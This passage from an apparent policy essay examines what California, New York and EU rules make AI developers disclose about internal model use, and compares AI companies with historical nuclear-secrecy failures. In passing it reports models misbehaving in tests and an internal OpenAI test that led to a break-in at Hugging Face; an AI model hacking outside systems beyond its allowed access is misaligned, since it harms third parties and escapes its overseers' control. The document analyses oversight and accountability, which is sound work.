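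The total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. If models misbehaved in 5 per cent of 400,000 runs, there would be 20,000 incidents. Severity matters more than the total, and outsiders have little information about it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Commercial pressure evidently doesn't always prevent a pause, but the company alone decided when it was safe to continue.

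### What the law makes companies disclose

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that cover some internal use of AI models. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| Rules | What developers must disclose about internal use | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
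| California's SB 53 | How they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, plus regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months | The public gets the general account; the state's emergency office gets the summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | The public, and an office within the state's financial regulator | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
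| EU code of practice | For each of the most advanced models they put on the market, how they have used it, including to develop or test other models | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |

California's law is the most direct about internal use, but most of its categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and the broader bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls the veto a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

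SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger by chance may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California is still working out how to implement SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

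The European rules have a different gap, because their main duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes this as a structural loophole, since the OpenAI model was still in internal testing. Illinois has gone further by naming development as a trigger, though according to 虎嗅网 the core disclosure duties in American state laws still depend on deployment.

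Lawyers disagree about how large the European gap is. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not qualify for this exemption. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

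Companies also have to judge which incidents to report, because the Act requires them to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but isn't entirely clear about how serious they must be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a European Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Ortega, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. A regulator could set the list instead, which would leave companies less room to interpret the requirement in their own favour.

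The AI Office can ask AI companies for information without waiting for reports. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Much of what companies disclose about internal use will go to officials rather than the public. California, for example, exempts the risk summaries from its public records law. The public will depend on those officials to act on what they learn, as it once depended on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

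### The old mechanisms in AI companies

The table compares the main causes of harm and weak accountability in the historical cases with the evidence about AI developers. A "yes" means the cause is present, not that it will do as much damage as it did before.

| Mechanism, with a historical example | Present in AI development? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals obtain the knowledge despite secrecy (Soviet spies at Los Alamos) | Yes | Open-weight models follow public closed ones within months; US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation; researchers change jobs |
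| Outsiders bear a risk they don't know about (Hanford, Sverdlovsk) | Yes, with much less known harm | An internal OpenAI test led to the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Staff see a warning and carry on (Green Run) | Yes, in at least one case | Constantin's account of the alerts at OpenAI in May and June |
| Workers know too little to work safely (Oak Ridge) | No clear evidence | Employees know enough about unreleased models to argue over them, according to Mills |
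| Dissent fails to reach or move the people in charge (Franck Report, Szilard petition) | Partly | Staff fear that executives will put profits first, but they can speak through the press |
| Managers hide information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits (AEC memorandum of 1947) | The motive exists; no clear evidence of the practice | Anthropic gave commercial and security reasons for its redactions; OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
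| The organisation promoting the technology judges its safety (AEC) | Largely | Companies decide what to train and use internally; American state laws mainly require disclosure |
| Overseers depend on the programme for information (NSA telephone records) | Yes, though less so where evaluators work inside | Officials receive the companies' own risk summaries; embedded evaluators see what the companies agree to show them |
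| Developers race a rival whose progress they can't see (German bomb, missile gap) | Partly | Competitors' public models are close in ability, so the race is real, but nobody outside can measure the unreleased ones |
| Lessons don't reach others who run the same risk (Mayak explosion) | Partly | OpenAI published a technical report on its worst incident, but many other incidents remain private, according to Mills |
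| The public learns of a danger only decades later (plutonium injections) | Not in the known cases | OpenAI's report took little more than a month, but nobody can measure the delay for incidents that are still secret |
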